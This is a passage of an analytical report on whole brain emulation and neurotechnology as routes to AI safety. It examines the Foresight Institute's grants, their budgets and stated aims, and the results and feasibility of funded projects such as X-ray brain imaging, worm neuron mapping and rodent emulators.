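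Exact prediction is too strict a test for such a twin, as it is for an emulation. Mineault and colleagues prefer to test whether an observer could distinguish the virtual animal's behaviour from a real animal's in many environments, including unfamiliar ones. But a twin could pass this test by behaving like a typical rat, which in Sandberg and Bostrom's terms would be success at the level of the species, not the individual.

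### A million hours, a trillion tokens

The figures that Rao reports from Mineault's Berkeley talk, a trillion tokens from a million hours of recordings, imply a rate of

10^12 / (10^6 × 3,600) ≈ 278 tokens per second

The rate of 278 tokens a second is plausible, but it depends almost entirely on what counts as a token. If every spike is a token, 56 neurons firing five times a second would produce about that many. A thousand such neurons would produce a trillion tokens in 56,000 hours instead of a million. An EEG with 64 channels, each measured 250 times a second, yields 16,000 numbers a second. A developer would have to compress these almost sixtyfold to reach 278 tokens a second. A trillion tokens could therefore contain very different amounts of information about a brain.

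Six months after the talk, Mineault and colleagues counted about 100,000 hours of recordings in free archives, a tenth of the amount in the estimate. The largest share came from electrodes inside the heads of epilepsy patients, whom doctors often monitor around the clock for a week. For single neurons in animals, the archives held about 3.3 million neuron-hours (a neuron-hour is one neuron recorded for one hour). Even if each neuron fired five times a second and each spike counted as a token, the total would be only 59 billion tokens. The ten largest datasets supplied more than 94% of the neuron-hours in the main archive for such recordings, mostly from mice and zebrafish.

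Models of neural activity will get more data, but they improve slowly with it. Several studies have found that each equal step in performance requires multiplying the data, as with language models. Mineault and colleagues calculated that the number of neurons scientists can record at once doubles every 1.6 years with imaging but only every 5.2 years with electrodes. They projected that by 2035 imaging would reach 10 million neurons, about a seventh of a mouse brain, and electrodes would reach 10,000, about one in every nine million neurons in a human brain. The electrode figure is the relevant one for people, since calcium imaging relies on indicators that scientists normally introduce into an animal's cells.

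Recording every neuron may be unnecessary, because neurons often vary together. In *C. elegans*, about 30 independent patterns accounted for the activity that Mineault and colleagues could measure reliably. Their projections for a mouse ranged from about 10,000 patterns to a million, depending on the experiment. That range is too wide to determine how many electrodes would be enough. The animals in these experiments also did very little compared with what they do in a lifetime.

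This is one reason BCI companies are of interest. A thousand people who let a company record from their implants for three hours a day would provide over a million hours of data in a year. *Towards foundation models of human cognition through scalable brain computer interfaces* (Oxley, 2025) addressed the subject at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, two months after the San Francisco workshop. But where the electrodes sit matters as much as the number of hours. Synchron's implant sits in a blood vessel beside the motor cortex, where it can pick up an intention to move. A model trained on such recordings might become very good at moving a cursor without capturing much about what its users value.

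### Can brain data make other AI systems safer?

*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, by Mineault and colleagues, makes the fullest case for using neuroscience in this way and assesses eight proposals. Three are to build models of the senses, of a brain and body, and of the brain's detailed biology. The other five are to tune AI on brain data, to work out what goals guide the brain's learning, to train AI through stages like those of evolution, to scale up psychologists' models of thought, and to inspect artificial networks with neuroscientists' methods. The Foresight Institute's 2025 programme also listed a talk by Mineault, "NeuroAI for AI Safety: Opportunities & Roadblocks".

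Mineault and colleagues would copy only selected human properties, such as reliable perception, cooperation and the ability to understand other minds. They reject the idea that a system is safe because it is human, since people fight wars, favour their own group and misuse their intelligence, and a faithful copy would do the same. Copying selectively gives up much of emulation's original attraction, because somebody again has to decide which human traits are good and find out how the brain produces them.

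Most of the experimental evidence concerns robustness, the ability to cope with unexpected inputs. An image classifier can fail when someone adds noise to a picture or makes a tiny, carefully chosen change to it (an adversarial attack). The same changes rarely fool people or monkeys, so researchers have tried to train networks to process pictures more like a brain does.

They show an animal a set of pictures and record its neurons, then show the same pictures to the network. In one version, they calculate how similar the brain's responses are to each pair of pictures, B_ij, and how similar the activity in a chosen layer of the network is, M_ij. Training then minimises

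L = L_task + λ Σ (B_ij − M_ij)²

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and λ sets how much the match with the brain matters. Because the comparison is between pairs of pictures, nobody has to decide which artificial unit corresponds to which neuron. The same method can work for a language model if a scanner records people's brain activity while they read or listen to a text that the model also processes.

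Researchers who used recordings of about 8,000 neurons from the visual cortex of mice reported a 22.5% rise in accuracy on noisy pictures. In another experiment, using data from 188 macaque neurons improved performance against adversarial attacks by roughly 10 to 21%. The largest gain, 37%, came from giving a network a first stage modelled on the macaque's visual cortex.

Mineault and colleagues point out that most of these studies compared their networks with ordinary ones. The best existing defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it the right answers. To compare the two, they ran a simulation with a robust artificial network in place of the brain and trained other networks to imitate it. With the smallest set of training data, accuracy under attack was:

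| Training method | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 45% |
| Matching the robust network's inner activity | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 68% |

Using both methods together improved on adversarial training alone by at most one percentage point. Mineault and colleagues estimate that developers could get the same gain by roughly doubling the computing power. In a further test on photographs, the benefit shrank and eventually disappeared as the researchers added noise to the activity the student network had to match, which is a serious problem because real recordings are noisy. They conclude that the direct path from brain data to robust AI is narrow, but still hope that understanding how brains achieve robustness could inspire better algorithms.

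Even a large gain would leave most of the alignment problem unsolved, because a network can learn to recognise a dog through heavy noise without learning anything about what people want. The broader hope is that requiring AI to match a human brain would rule out many of the dangerous systems that could act intelligently. Mineault and colleagues say this rests on assumptions that are hard to evaluate. One reason to doubt it is that they expect developers to refine a digital twin with reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task. Each round could pull the model away from the brain it was based on.

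A newer experiment with language-model technology has a similar limitation. McCay (2026) cites work by Short, Basart and Erisken, who used patterns in people's EEG to adjust a transformer's attention to each token, which improved its performance. This made the transformer more capable, but not necessarily safer. McCay and Michael Bain, who proposed a "neural democratisation of AI", worry that brain data could make AI less safe. If it lets developers build advanced models with less data and energy, more companies and countries could afford them, and regulators would have many more developers to watch.

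## The grant programmes

The Foresight Institute began offering grants in August 2023, three months after the Oxford workshop. It said in its launch announcement that it expected to give out $1 million to $1.2 million a year across three areas of AI safety that it thought were neglected. The first was neurotechnology, including brain-computer interfaces and both kinds of emulation. The second was computer security and cryptography for AI systems. The third was research, mostly with game theory and simulations, on ways for many powerful AI systems to coexist without colluding against people.

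Emulation was therefore only part of one of three funding areas, and most of the sums Foresight has published since are also totals for a whole programme. Its calls for proposals do not divide the money between areas, so it is unclear how much has gone to emulation alone.

### Ten projects and one donor

Foresight soon had more good applications than it could fund. After the first round, it appealed for donations on Manifund, a website where charitable projects raise money. By then, it had granted a total of $440,000 to ten projects across all three areas, though it believed they could have made good use of $2.4 million. Another twelve applications, for between $890,000 and $3.1 million, seemed worthy of support but received nothing.

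By these figures, Foresight could usefully have spent between $3.3 million and $5.5 million in its first round. It was asking for donations at the time, so it had a reason to judge the unfunded proposals generously.

The programme relied on one recurring donation of about $1 million a year, almost its entire budget, from a donor the appeal does not name. Losing that donation could have ended the grants. Foresight had been looking for other donors from the start, and its launch newsletter asked for additional funders who would help it "change the destiny of AI timelines".

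The Foresight Institute sought at least $5,000 on Manifund, with a goal of $1 million and a maximum of $3 million. It planned to add 80% of the money to the grants and spend the rest on running the programme, including checks on applicants, advisers' fees and evaluation. It is unclear how much the appeal raised.

Foresight also told donors that the programme could fail if the projects turned out worse than expected, or if they succeeded in areas that made no difference to AI safety. The second risk is greater for emulation, because a team could build a better microscope and meet every milestone without making AI any safer. Foresight offered to fund studies of why one of its chosen areas might not be worth pursuing.

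### Growth and a smaller successor

By January 2025 the programme had more than quadrupled in size. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), the Foresight Institute offered $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year across four areas, including a new one on using AI to automate research and forecasting. This would have covered the highest estimate of demand from the first round. Foresight did not say who had paid for the increase.

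At the end of 2025 the Foresight Institute announced a successor programme to mark its fortieth anniversary in 2026. The institute's *AI for Safety and Science Nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area* describes two hubs where researchers would receive grants, office space and computing power. The new programme covered seven areas, adding private AI, longevity and nanotechnology. The institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* puts the programme's total funding at about $3 million a year. The funders it names are Protocol Labs, which had helped sponsor the Berkeley workshop, and the investment firms Gigafund and 100 Plus Capital. It also mentions private funders without naming them.

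The last column of this table shows what neurotechnology would have received if Foresight had divided the money equally. It is only an illustration.

| Announced | Total per year | Areas | Equal share for neurotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | $1–1.2 million | 3 | $330,000–400,000 |
| January 2025 | $4.5–5.5 million | 4 | $1.1–1.4 million |
| Late 2025, for 2026 | About $3 million | 7 | About $430,000 |

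The real share in 2026 may be higher, since Foresight gives larger grants in the areas closest to AI safety than in longevity and nanotechnology. But neurotechnology probably had much less money available than the year before.

Two of Foresight's own descriptions give higher figures for its grants than its calls for proposals do, one for neurotechnology and the other for the programme's early days. In *Foresight's 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop* (2025), a listing for the San Francisco meeting, Foresight said it gave $5 million a year in grants for "neurotech for safe AI". But in a call for proposals that summer, it planned to spend about $5 million on all four areas together. In *Fund the science and technology of the future*, a page for donors, Foresight puts its AI safety grants at $2 million to $5 million a year since August 2023. The lower figure is hard to reconcile with an initial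 budget of about $1 million. The page also lists longevity, nanotechnology and space among the fields these grants support, so the totals may cover more than AI safety.

### From aligned minds to a "defensive position"

At the launch, Foresight wanted neurotechnology to produce "human-aligned software intelligence". This reflected Duettmann's argument at the Oxford workshop that a copied human brain would already have human values.

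The claim soon weakened. In Rao's report on the 2024 workshop, the grants were for emulations that would be "easier to align" than AGI. By January 2025 Foresight was describing emulations as "interpretable and alignable". An alignable mind, unlike an aligned one, still has to be given the right values. Foresight had therefore stopped promising that nobody would have to solve that problem, which was what had made emulation attractive to safety researchers. The new wording is easier to defend, given the doubts about value drift and crude early copies that participants had raised at Berkeley.

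The January 2025 call also had a new heading for the area, "Neurotech to Integrate with or Compete Against AGI". Under it, the call listed brain-computer interfaces first, then full and lo-fi emulation. People could integrate with AGI through an implant, or compete with it by becoming more capable or running emulations, but neither would necessarily make AGI itself safer.

That summer Foresight stopped inviting general applications and began asking for specific kinds of work. Foresight Institute's *New $5M RFPs* counts 39 of these across the four areas. There were four in neurotechnology:

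- AI models tuned on brain and behavioural data
- lo-fi emulations
- secure brain-computer interfaces
- AI designs based on biology, together with neuroscientists' methods for inspecting AI

Full emulation was not on the list. Applicants could still propose it, but Foresight had "a much higher bar" for anything it had not asked for. In a longer version of the neurotechnology call, Foresight said it wanted to make AI safer by taking ideas from the brain, and to help people "remain relevant" as AI became more powerful. Still, four of the eight projects it gave as examples of past grants are explicitly about emulation or uploading, including a report on the field and a study of how neurons in *C. elegans* respond to their inputs. The others include an imaging method, a review of brain-computer interfaces and AE Studio's work on self-other overlap.

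Foresight's 2026 programme included full emulation again, in an area that also covered brain-computer interfaces. Foresight now valued the area for its potential to improve "humanity's defensive position as AI advances". That phrase is vague enough that a faster implant might qualify, as might a mouse connectome if its makers could plausibly explain how it would eventually help. Applicants would have benefited from knowing what the defence was against and how an emulation would provide it.

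Foresight Institute's most recent call, the *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, has a deadline of 31 October 2026 and is the first to give emulation its own heading. It invites both high- and low-fidelity projects and calls emulation "a promising alternative to misaligned AI". It also returns to the idea of integrating or competing with AGI, but it first lists the benefits for medicine, longevity and space exploration, which Foresight considers enough to justify enthusiasm.

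In the overview of the same call, also titled *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, the Foresight Institute groups emulation with nanotechnology and life extension as "the work a good AI transition makes possible". This reverses the original plan from 2023, in which emulation was supposed to help people survive the arrival of AGI rather than come after it. The two aims call for different projects. A team with a fifteen-year plan for copying a brain would suit the new aim well, but would be of little use for the original one if AGI arrived within five years.

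### Rules that favour short projects

Under the January 2025 rules, Foresight's reviewers first checked that a project was within scope. At least three technical advisers then assessed it, while Foresight interviewed the applicant for fifteen minutes. Applicants could expect a decision 8 to 12 weeks after each quarterly deadline. Foresight usually paid the whole grant at once, but it might pay for a large, multi-year project in stages, with agreed milestones to meet before each payment. All grantees had to report twice a year.

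Past grants had ranged from $10,000 to more than $300,000, and Foresight set no formal maximum. Overheads, such as a university's charge for buildings and administration, could add no more than 10% to the direct cost of the research. Foresight would not pay for general alignment research, because other funders already did.

Applicants had to show how their work would reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, and that it could make meaningful progress before AGI arrived. Foresight preferred projects that would produce concrete results within one to three years. This preference is reasonable for a funder that expects AGI soon, but it puts slower routes such as hi-fi emulation at a disadvantage. The Berkeley participants had estimated that hi-fi emulation of a human would need about ten years of research and development, and about five years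 to construct the first emulation. A hi-fi researcher could qualify only by proposing a small early step and arguing that the remaining steps could also be finished before AGI.

The 2026 programme added a preference for projects that use AI as their main tool and for people who work at one of the hubs. Foresight accepts requests for money alone only in exceptional cases. These preferences help people who write software more than people who collect data, because a neuroscientist can't easily move mice, microscopes and animal research permits to a hub such as the one in Berlin. Both routes to emulation are short of data, so the preferences could steer money away from one of the field's main bottlenecks. The October 2026 call partly offsets this by including cheaper brain mapping and better ways to record behaviour and neural activity among the work it funds. It also lets researchers visit a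 hub for short, intensive periods of work.

That call also introduced a stricter rule on openness. Earlier in 2026, Foresight preferred open-source projects but allowed exceptions for good reasons. Now grantees must publish their code, data and other results. Other researchers can then check and reuse the work, which is valuable in a small field. But participants in the 2023 and 2024 workshops had worried that findings about the brain would help people build unaligned AGI, and a grantee who makes such a finding would have to publish it. The rule makes it harder to meet Duettmann's third condition, that speeding up emulation must not create other dangers.

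Typical grants under the October call are $30,000 to $100,000. Applicants can let Foresight pass their proposals to Lightcone Commons for possible extra funding, which might help fund good projects that Foresight can't afford, a longstanding problem. Foresight expects reviews to take about three months, so most decisions should come in early 2027.

### The $20 million programme and the mouse prize

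Rao's report describes a much larger programme that Foresight proposed in 2024. The $20 million programme was to combine fast grants for many approaches with a grand prize for achieving whole brain emulation. An endowment was to pay for both out of its investments. The report also includes a call for donors and advisers.

At the end of 2025 the Foresight Institute (2025) was still asking for donations to a whole brain emulation endowment. By October 2026 the endowment was no longer on its donor page, where Foresight was still seeking money for a fellowship endowment. There is no public record that anyone funded the $20 million programme, or that Foresight launched it or formally dropped it.

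The programme would have been modest even if fully funded. If Foresight had invested the whole $20 million and spent 5% a year, it would have had $1 million annually for grants, the same as the recurring donation it already received. The grand prize would have paid out only after somebody succeeded, and the Berkeley participants estimated that a hi-fi human emulation would cost $2–4 billion. A team that won the entire $20 million would therefore recover at most 1% of its spending. Prizes can attract more investment than they pay out, but probably not a hundred times more.

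The other plan, a $1 million prize for a lo-fi emulation of a mouse brain, got further. Foresight announced in 2024 that it would launch the prize, and by mid-2025 it had opened the first stage. Foresight Institute's *Lo-Fi Mouse Emulation Prize* asks for proposals to record the natural behaviour and neural activity of mice in a particular environment, mainly so that a model can predict what a mouse will do next. Foresight planned to publish some of the data for the second stage and to use other recordings to test the models submitted in the second and third stages. The test data must be new to the teams, because a model could otherwise do well by memorising the answers.

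Foresight wanted the behaviour to be "high-entropy", which means varied and hard to guess. If a mouse does each of several things with probability p_i, the entropy of its behaviour in bits is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

A mouse in a bare cage might sit still 95% of the time and walk the other 5%, which gives an entropy of only 0.29 bits. A model that always predicted sitting would be right 95% of the time without having learned anything about mice. If a mouse divided its time equally among eight activities, the entropy would be 3 bits, and a model that always predicted the same activity would be right only 12.5% of the time. The formula ignores the order of the activities, so a mouse that always did the eight in the same order would still be easy to predict. That is a good reason to record natural behaviour rather than a trained routine.

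In 2025 Foresight described itself as administering the prize. But its list of major prizes at the end of that year included only those for nanotechnology, computer security and memes, and its 2026 donor page does not mention an emulation prize. There is no record of an award at any stage. The prize seems to have lapsed after the first call, though Foresight may still be judging the proposals.

A million dollars was more realistic here than in the plan for a grand prize. It was a tenth to a fifth of the $5–10 million that the lo-fi group at Berkeley had estimated for a mouse, and a twentieth of the $20 million in the workshop's comparison. It could have paid for a useful shared collection of recordings, but probably not for the emulation.

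### What the grants can buy

The next table compares the Berkeley workshop's rough cost estimates with $5 million a year, the middle of the range Foresight offered in 2025. It assumes Foresight spent the entire budget on one goal and nothing on its other areas.

| Goal | Estimated cost | Years of the whole budget |
|---|---|---|
| First version of prosocial AI | $1 million | 0.2 |
| Lo-fi mouse emulation | $5–10 million, or $20 million and more | 1–2, or 4 and more |
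| Mouse connectome | $30–400 million | 6–80 |
| Lo-fi human emulation | $1–2 billion | 200–400 |
| Hi-fi human emulation | $2–4 billion | 400–800 |

Government programmes for mapping brains are much larger than Foresight's. In the first round of BRAIN CONNECTS, the US National Institutes of Health awarded 11 grants worth a projected $150 million over five years. The average grant provides about $2.7 million a year, almost as much as Foresight's entire programme for 2026.

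A $10,000 grant would pay for about ten hours in an fMRI scanner or, at the rates in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, for outsourced proofreading of 25 pyramidal neurons from a mouse's cortex. A laboratory with $300,000 could buy one of the fast light-sheet microscopes that Collins and colleagues priced, but would have no money left for staff to operate it. On their assumptions, the microscope would take between four and five years to image one expanded mouse brain.

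These sums go further when the main cost is one person's time. They can pay for a survey of the field, a piece of software, a test of a new imaging method on a small sample, or a limited experiment, such as the recordings from small "microislands" of neurons that appear in Foresight Institute's *New AI Grantees*. At the Oxford workshop, the imaging survey and the search for a minimum upload were each estimated to cost $50,000 or less, so a typical grant would have covered either.

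The argument for such grants is that larger funders can learn from the results. If a $100,000 pilot has a 10% chance of revealing a flaw that would make a proposed $20 million project worthless, it saves the funder $2 million on average, twenty times its cost. A successful pilot can also help a team raise more money. Foresight described its grant for the *C. elegans* study as seed funding for a much larger project.

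This reasoning assumes that someone has $20 million to spend. That is easier to imagine for a mouse connectome now that IFP expects the price to fall to tens of millions of dollars. Governments and medical charities have their own reasons to pay for one. Fewer funders have a reason to pay for the later steps that matter mainly to emulation, such as turning the connectome into a working model of one particular animal and testing whether the model kept that animal's memories.

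## What the funded projects did and found

Three of the Foresight-funded projects have led to papers: Logan Collins's X-ray imaging of swollen brain tissue, Catalin Mitelut's plan for copying rodents, and AE Studio's attempt to make language models more honest. Of three others, one set out to measure what every neuron in a worm does, one to make living brain tissue more transparent, and one to grow a simulated brain from a single cell. Foresight's public descriptions of those three include aims but no results. Of the six, only AE Studio's project tested anything on an AI system.

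### Scanning swollen tissue with X-rays

Collins wants to combine expansion microscopy with X-ray microtomography at a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator that produces extremely bright X-ray beams. In microtomography, a sample turns in the beam while a detector records thousands of shadows from different angles, and a computer combines them into a three-dimensional image. The method doesn't require cutting the tissue into ultrathin slices, and the beam covers a wide area at once.

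In *Mapping the Human Brain with Expansion X-ray Microscopy*, Collins (2023) told the Oxford workshop that a single purpose-built beamline could image an entire human brain in about a year. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Feasibility of mapping the human brain with expansion x-ray microscopy*, which reposts Collins's announcement of an essay on the idea, gives a price of roughly $10 million. The Berkeley participants gave a similar figure, $10–20 million, for building a custom X-ray facility.

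The version in the talk would expand the brain to four times its original width. The detector would record voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 300 nanometres wide, so each would cover 75 nanometres of the original tissue, which is wider than the thinnest axons. Collins later revised the plan to elevenfold expansion, so that each voxel would cover 27 nanometres.

But swelling tissue to E times its width multiplies its volume by E³. Collins (2026), in *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy*, puts the speed of current synchrotron systems at up to 0.5 cubic millimetres a minute with 300-nanometre voxels. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so the imaging time in minutes is

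T = 1,200,000 × E³ / 0.5

For a mouse brain, the first number is about 500.

| Expansion | Voxel width in the original tissue | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 nm | 17 hours | 4.6 years |
| 4 times | 75 nm | 44 days | 290 years |
| 11 times | 27 nm | 2.5 years | 6,100 years |
| 20 times | 15 nm | 15 years | 36,500 years |

At today's speeds, one beamline could not image even an unexpanded human brain in a year. The revised plan would need equipment about 6,000 times faster. Collins expects larger detectors to help, but the gap is very large. Even 27 nanometres may be too coarse, since Collins thinks software needs voxels around 10 to 20 nanometres wide if they are cubes.

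Imaging a human brain within a year would require many beamlines working in parallel. If each cost $10–20 million and ran at the current speed, the total would be $60–120 billion at elevenfold expansion or $3–6 billion at fourfold expansion. The lower range is about what light-sheet microscopes would cost for the same job, according to a comparison of imaging methods that Collins and colleagues published in *Cell Reports Methods* in 2025. Their more cautious conclusion that a human connectome remains a distant goal is easier to defend than the one-year claim. The X-ray method looks better for a mouse brain, which one beamline could image at elevenfold expansion in two and a half years.

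The first experiment tested the more basic question of whether X-rays can show anything in expanded tissue. Expanded tissue is mostly water and barely absorbs X-rays, so Collins paid a company, Panluminate, to expand a sample of mouse cortex to about 18 times its width and attach an enzyme to proteins throughout it. The enzyme deposited a dark polymer, and the company then deposited gold on the polymer. The sample shrank to about eight times its original width during this treatment. A technician at the University of Texas at Austin scanned it with a laboratory X-ray microscope, which is much slower than a synchrotron.

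The images showed cell bodies but not axons or dendrites. Collins believes nobody had seen cell bodies in expanded tissue with X-rays before. Gold had stuck in many of the wrong places, and the cell bodies were visible only because they had taken up less gold than their surroundings. The voxels, each spanning about 370 nanometres of the original tissue, were also too large to show thin axons, however good the stain.

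Scaling up would bring new problems. The gold penetrated only a few hundred micrometres into the gel, while a human brain at elevenfold expansion would be nearly two metres long and fill about 1,600 litres. A synchrotron beam would destroy the gel unless it was frozen first, and the gold might worsen the heat damage because it strongly absorbs X-rays. Collins plans to improve the stain before trying a synchrotron.

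Foresight's $20,000 grant paid for the whole experiment, a reasonable price for finding out which problem to solve next. The case for it as AI safety work is much weaker. According to the Foresight Institute, a human connectome could help scientists understand empathy and motivation, and so design AI that is closer to human interests. Each of those steps would take a research programme of its own, and a stain that shows only the shapes of cells would help little with the first.

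Collins also has competition from X-ray methods that need no expansion. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *X-rays bring high-resolution brain mapping within reach* describes work in Switzerland with ptychography, which reconstructs an image without a lens, from the way coherent X-rays scatter. A high-resolution scan could take days, but the institute has upgraded its synchrotron to supply up to a hundred times as many coherent X-rays, which could in principle make scans a hundred times faster. This method avoids the problems of swelling and gold staining, but scientists have so far used it only on samples smaller than a millimetre.

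Another grantee, Richie Kohman of the start-up Eon Systems, chose light microscopes. Foresight announced in *Fast Grants in Longevity Biotechnology & Molecular Nanotechnology* that he would write a "master protocol" for preparing whole mammalian brains. Eon has raised much more than Foresight's grants provide. Untapped Ventures, one of its investors, reports a first funding round of $3.5 million led by Protocol Labs, which also supports Foresight's programme. It is unclear whether the grant helped Eon raise that money.

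### Measuring what every neuron in a worm does

Even a perfect scan does not show how each neuron responds to the signals it receives. The "Complete Neuronal Input-Output Functions Project" aims to determine this for all 302 neurons of *C. elegans*. Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania proposed a project with the same aim and presumably received Foresight's grant.

An input-output function is a rule that gives a neuron's output y from its inputs and its internal state s:

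y = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, s)

Neuroscientists usually try to infer such rules by watching neurons and looking for patterns. In *Causal Perturbations to Whole Brain Emulate C. Elegans*, Kording calls this problem generally "ill-posed", meaning that the data do not determine the answer. For example, if two inputs always match, the rules y = x₁ + x₂ and y = 2x₁ fit the recordings equally well. An experimenter can tell them apart only by stimulating one input without the other.

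In *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (2023), Haspel, Kording and 35 other scientists therefore propose to disturb each input, and combinations of inputs, while observing all the outputs. They need to test combinations because a neuron might respond only when two others are active together, but doing so would take a long time. The worm has 302 neurons, which form 45,451 pairs and about 4.5 million groups of three. At ten seconds per trial, one pass through the pairs would take five days, and one pass through the groups of three almost a year and a half. Each neuron's response also depends on its state, so the experimenters would have to repeat many trials. They could divide the work among many worms, because their wiring is similar, and skip most combinations that share no target.

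The Foresight Institute, which gave the project seed funding, describes a planned collaboration of three groups. One would speed up electrical recording, one would collect molecular data, and one would build models from both. Molecular data could be especially useful for emulation, because if researchers could predict a neuron's behaviour from its molecules, they might be able to do the same for a preserved brain that nobody can stimulate.

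Kording's *A Focused Research Organization to Measure Complete Neuronal Input-Output Functions* proposed a temporary organisation to carry out the full project, which would build tools and share its data and code. It is unclear whether anyone funded the organisation. Boyden and Kording were still arguing for this kind of work in 2025, which suggests that much of it remained to be done.

On the forecasting site Metaculus (2023), sixteen people gave a 25% chance that, if the organisation had funding by 2025, someone would build a model before 2031 that could predict how every neuron in the worm responds when one is stimulated. That is easier than predicting the effects of stimulating neurons in combination. Sixteen people is a small group, but their estimate is sobering given that biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986.

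Studying a worm can't reveal much about human values, so Foresight's hope that the project will lead to "more predictable and controllable AI systems" is a distant one. But the project would be a good test of high-fidelity emulation. If scientists failed to infer function from structure with 302 neurons that they can stimulate one by one, there would be little reason to expect success with the human brain's 86 billion. Success with the worm would be less informative, because most of its neurons signal with gradual changes in voltage, while those in a human brain mostly use spikes.

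### Seeing deeper into a living brain

Experimenters can watch neurons throughout a living worm because it is small and transparent. A mammal's brain scatters light, so microscopes give a clear view only near the surface. Foresight funded a project to develop silicon nanoparticles that would reduce the scattering without harming the animal. *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* lists Uwe Kortshagen of the University of Minnesota, who presumably leads this work, among its grantees.

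A material's refractive index measures how much it slows light, and light scatters where it passes between materials with different indices. The fatty membranes and proteins of a cell have a higher index than the watery fluid around them. Silicon has a much higher index than either, so the particles would presumably work by raising the fluid's index closer to that of the cells. Scattering is roughly proportional to the square of the difference, so halving the difference would cut scattering to about a quarter, and light would travel about four times as far before it scattered.

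This could have a dramatic effect on what a microscope can see. The share of light that reaches a depth z without scattering is

e^(−z/ℓ)

where ℓ is the average distance light travels before it scatters. If ℓ is 0.1 millimetres, only about one part in 22,000 reaches a depth of one millimetre unscattered. If the particles increased ℓ to 0.4 millimetres, 8% would. But at five millimetres, which is still inside a mouse's brain, the share would be only about four parts in a million. Imaging activity throughout the brain, which the Foresight Institute gives as the purpose, would need a larger improvement than this example assumes, or other methods as well.

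The project supports AI safety only indirectly. Better recordings would help people train lo-fi models or check emulations, but they would be just as useful to a company seeking ideas for more capable AI. Foresight does not explain in its description why safety would benefit more.

### A Turing test for a copied rodent

Mitelut's project uses recordings to train a model of a whole animal. Foresight funded it under a title that referred to a Turing test for "cloning of biological organisms". In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. For a rodent, the judge could be a person or a program that compares the real animal's behaviour with the model's. In a talk for Foresight, Mitelut suggested that lo-fi emulation might be achievable sooner than recording every neuron of an animal behaving naturally.

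Mitelut (2024), in *A theory of neural emulators*, sets out the reasoning. An experimenter divides the brain into parcels and records the activity in each, along with the animal's behaviour. One neural network, R, learns to predict the next state of the parcels, w, from their previous state and any outside stimulus, s. Another, E, learns what behaviour goes with each state:

w_t = R(w_{t−1}, s_{t−1})

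behaviour_t = E(w_t)

Neither network needs a theory of how the brain works. Mitelut expects the copy to improve as the parcels get smaller and the recordings longer, and calls a copy's accuracy its "capacity". Mitelut wants to find out by experiment how small the parcels must be.

Mitelut also makes the bolder claim that a good enough model could have the animal's conscious experiences. This rests on a conjecture that behaviour and experience depend only on the pattern of brain activity, not on what caused it. The main evidence is that when surgeons apply a current to an awake patient's brain, the patient may feel an emotion, see an image or want to move, even though the cause is outside the brain.

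This shows that an outside cause can set off an experience, but not that a computer reproducing the pattern would have one. The current acts on a living brain, whose own circuits then produce the experience, and Mitelut accepts that the current probably engages specific circuits. The conjecture also matters for ethics, because if it is right, the concern at Berkeley that lo-fi models might suffer becomes more serious.

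The paper proposes using electrodes that pick up the combined electrical signals of many neurons. Each parcel's signal would be measured a thousand times a second, and Mitelut counts each measurement as one token. Recording 32 parcels in one rodent for 30 days would give about 83 billion tokens, and recording 128 parcels in 15 rodents for two years would give about 120 trillion. Mitelut compares the larger figure with an estimate of the data used to train GPT-4.

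The comparison overstates how much information the rodent data contain. A combined signal changes little from one millisecond to the next, so most of these tokens repeat what the model already has. The parcels are also very coarse, since each of the 128 in a mouse's brain would represent more than half a million neurons. A model trained on such data might predict when a mouse will groom or run without capturing much of what distinguishes that mouse from another.

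A Turing test could hide this weakness if it were too short. A judge who only guesses is right half the time, with a typical error of

√(0.25 / n)

after n clips. With 100 clips the typical error is five percentage points, so a judge who could really spot the copy 55% of the time would look much like one who was guessing. With 10,000 clips the error falls to half a point. And to test for a copy of one animal, not just of a typical mouse, the judge would have to pick out that animal's model from models or recordings of its littermates.

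The paper's stated contributions are definitions, conjectures and a method for building emulators, so it proposes a plan without carrying it out. It is unclear whether Mitelut has since trained an emulator on which the test could be run. The work did continue at Netholabs, a company that wants to build the first digital twins of rodents. The PL Network, a directory of people and companies connected with Protocol Labs, lists Mitelut as the company's founder and chief executive. Netholabs automates the recording of brain activity and behaviour over long periods. Its profile gives its ultimate goal as scaling laws for emulating and uploading humans, which would describe how a copy improves with more data or a larger model.

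On its website, however, Netholabs calls itself a laboratory "building general intelligence at biological efficiency". It expects models trained on neural data to lead to more efficient AI and more capable robots. The site lists Foresight among the partners and affiliates, along with Nvidia's programme for start-ups and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a charitable funder. This is close to the spillover into AGI that participants at the Oxford and Berkeley workshops had feared. The company may still do useful work on emulation, but a funder who cares about safety would need a reason to think this will matter more than its work on general intelligence.

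### Growing a brain instead of scanning one

Roman Bauer of the University of Surrey proposed simulating how a brain develops from a single precursor cell, in the hope of avoiding both the scan and the recordings. In such a model, each simulated cell follows local rules about when to divide, where to move, what kind of cell to become and where to grow its fibres. The wiring emerges from these rules, so the modeller doesn't have to specify it. Reaching the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take at least 37 rounds of division.

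The approach is attractive because the rules might be far more compact than the wiring they produce. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes. A human brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, and specifying which of 86 billion neurons a synapse leads to takes 37 bits. A plain list of the connections would therefore fill more than 460 terabytes, about 600,000 times as much as the genome.

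The genome is too small to list individual synapses, so a real brain's wiring must also depend on chance and experience. A simulation that started from a cell would therefore at best grow a human brain without any particular person's memories or character. Sandberg and Bostrom call this a "species generic" emulation.

That weakens the safety argument considerably, because the emulation would not inherit any particular person's values. It would have whatever drives its genes produce, and would need a body, senses and something like a childhood. Whoever ran the simulation would have to raise it well and decide what it should learn to care about. The method would be more useful as a supplement to scanning, for example to fill in damaged parts of a connectome with wiring that could plausibly have grown there.

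### Training a language model to treat others like itself

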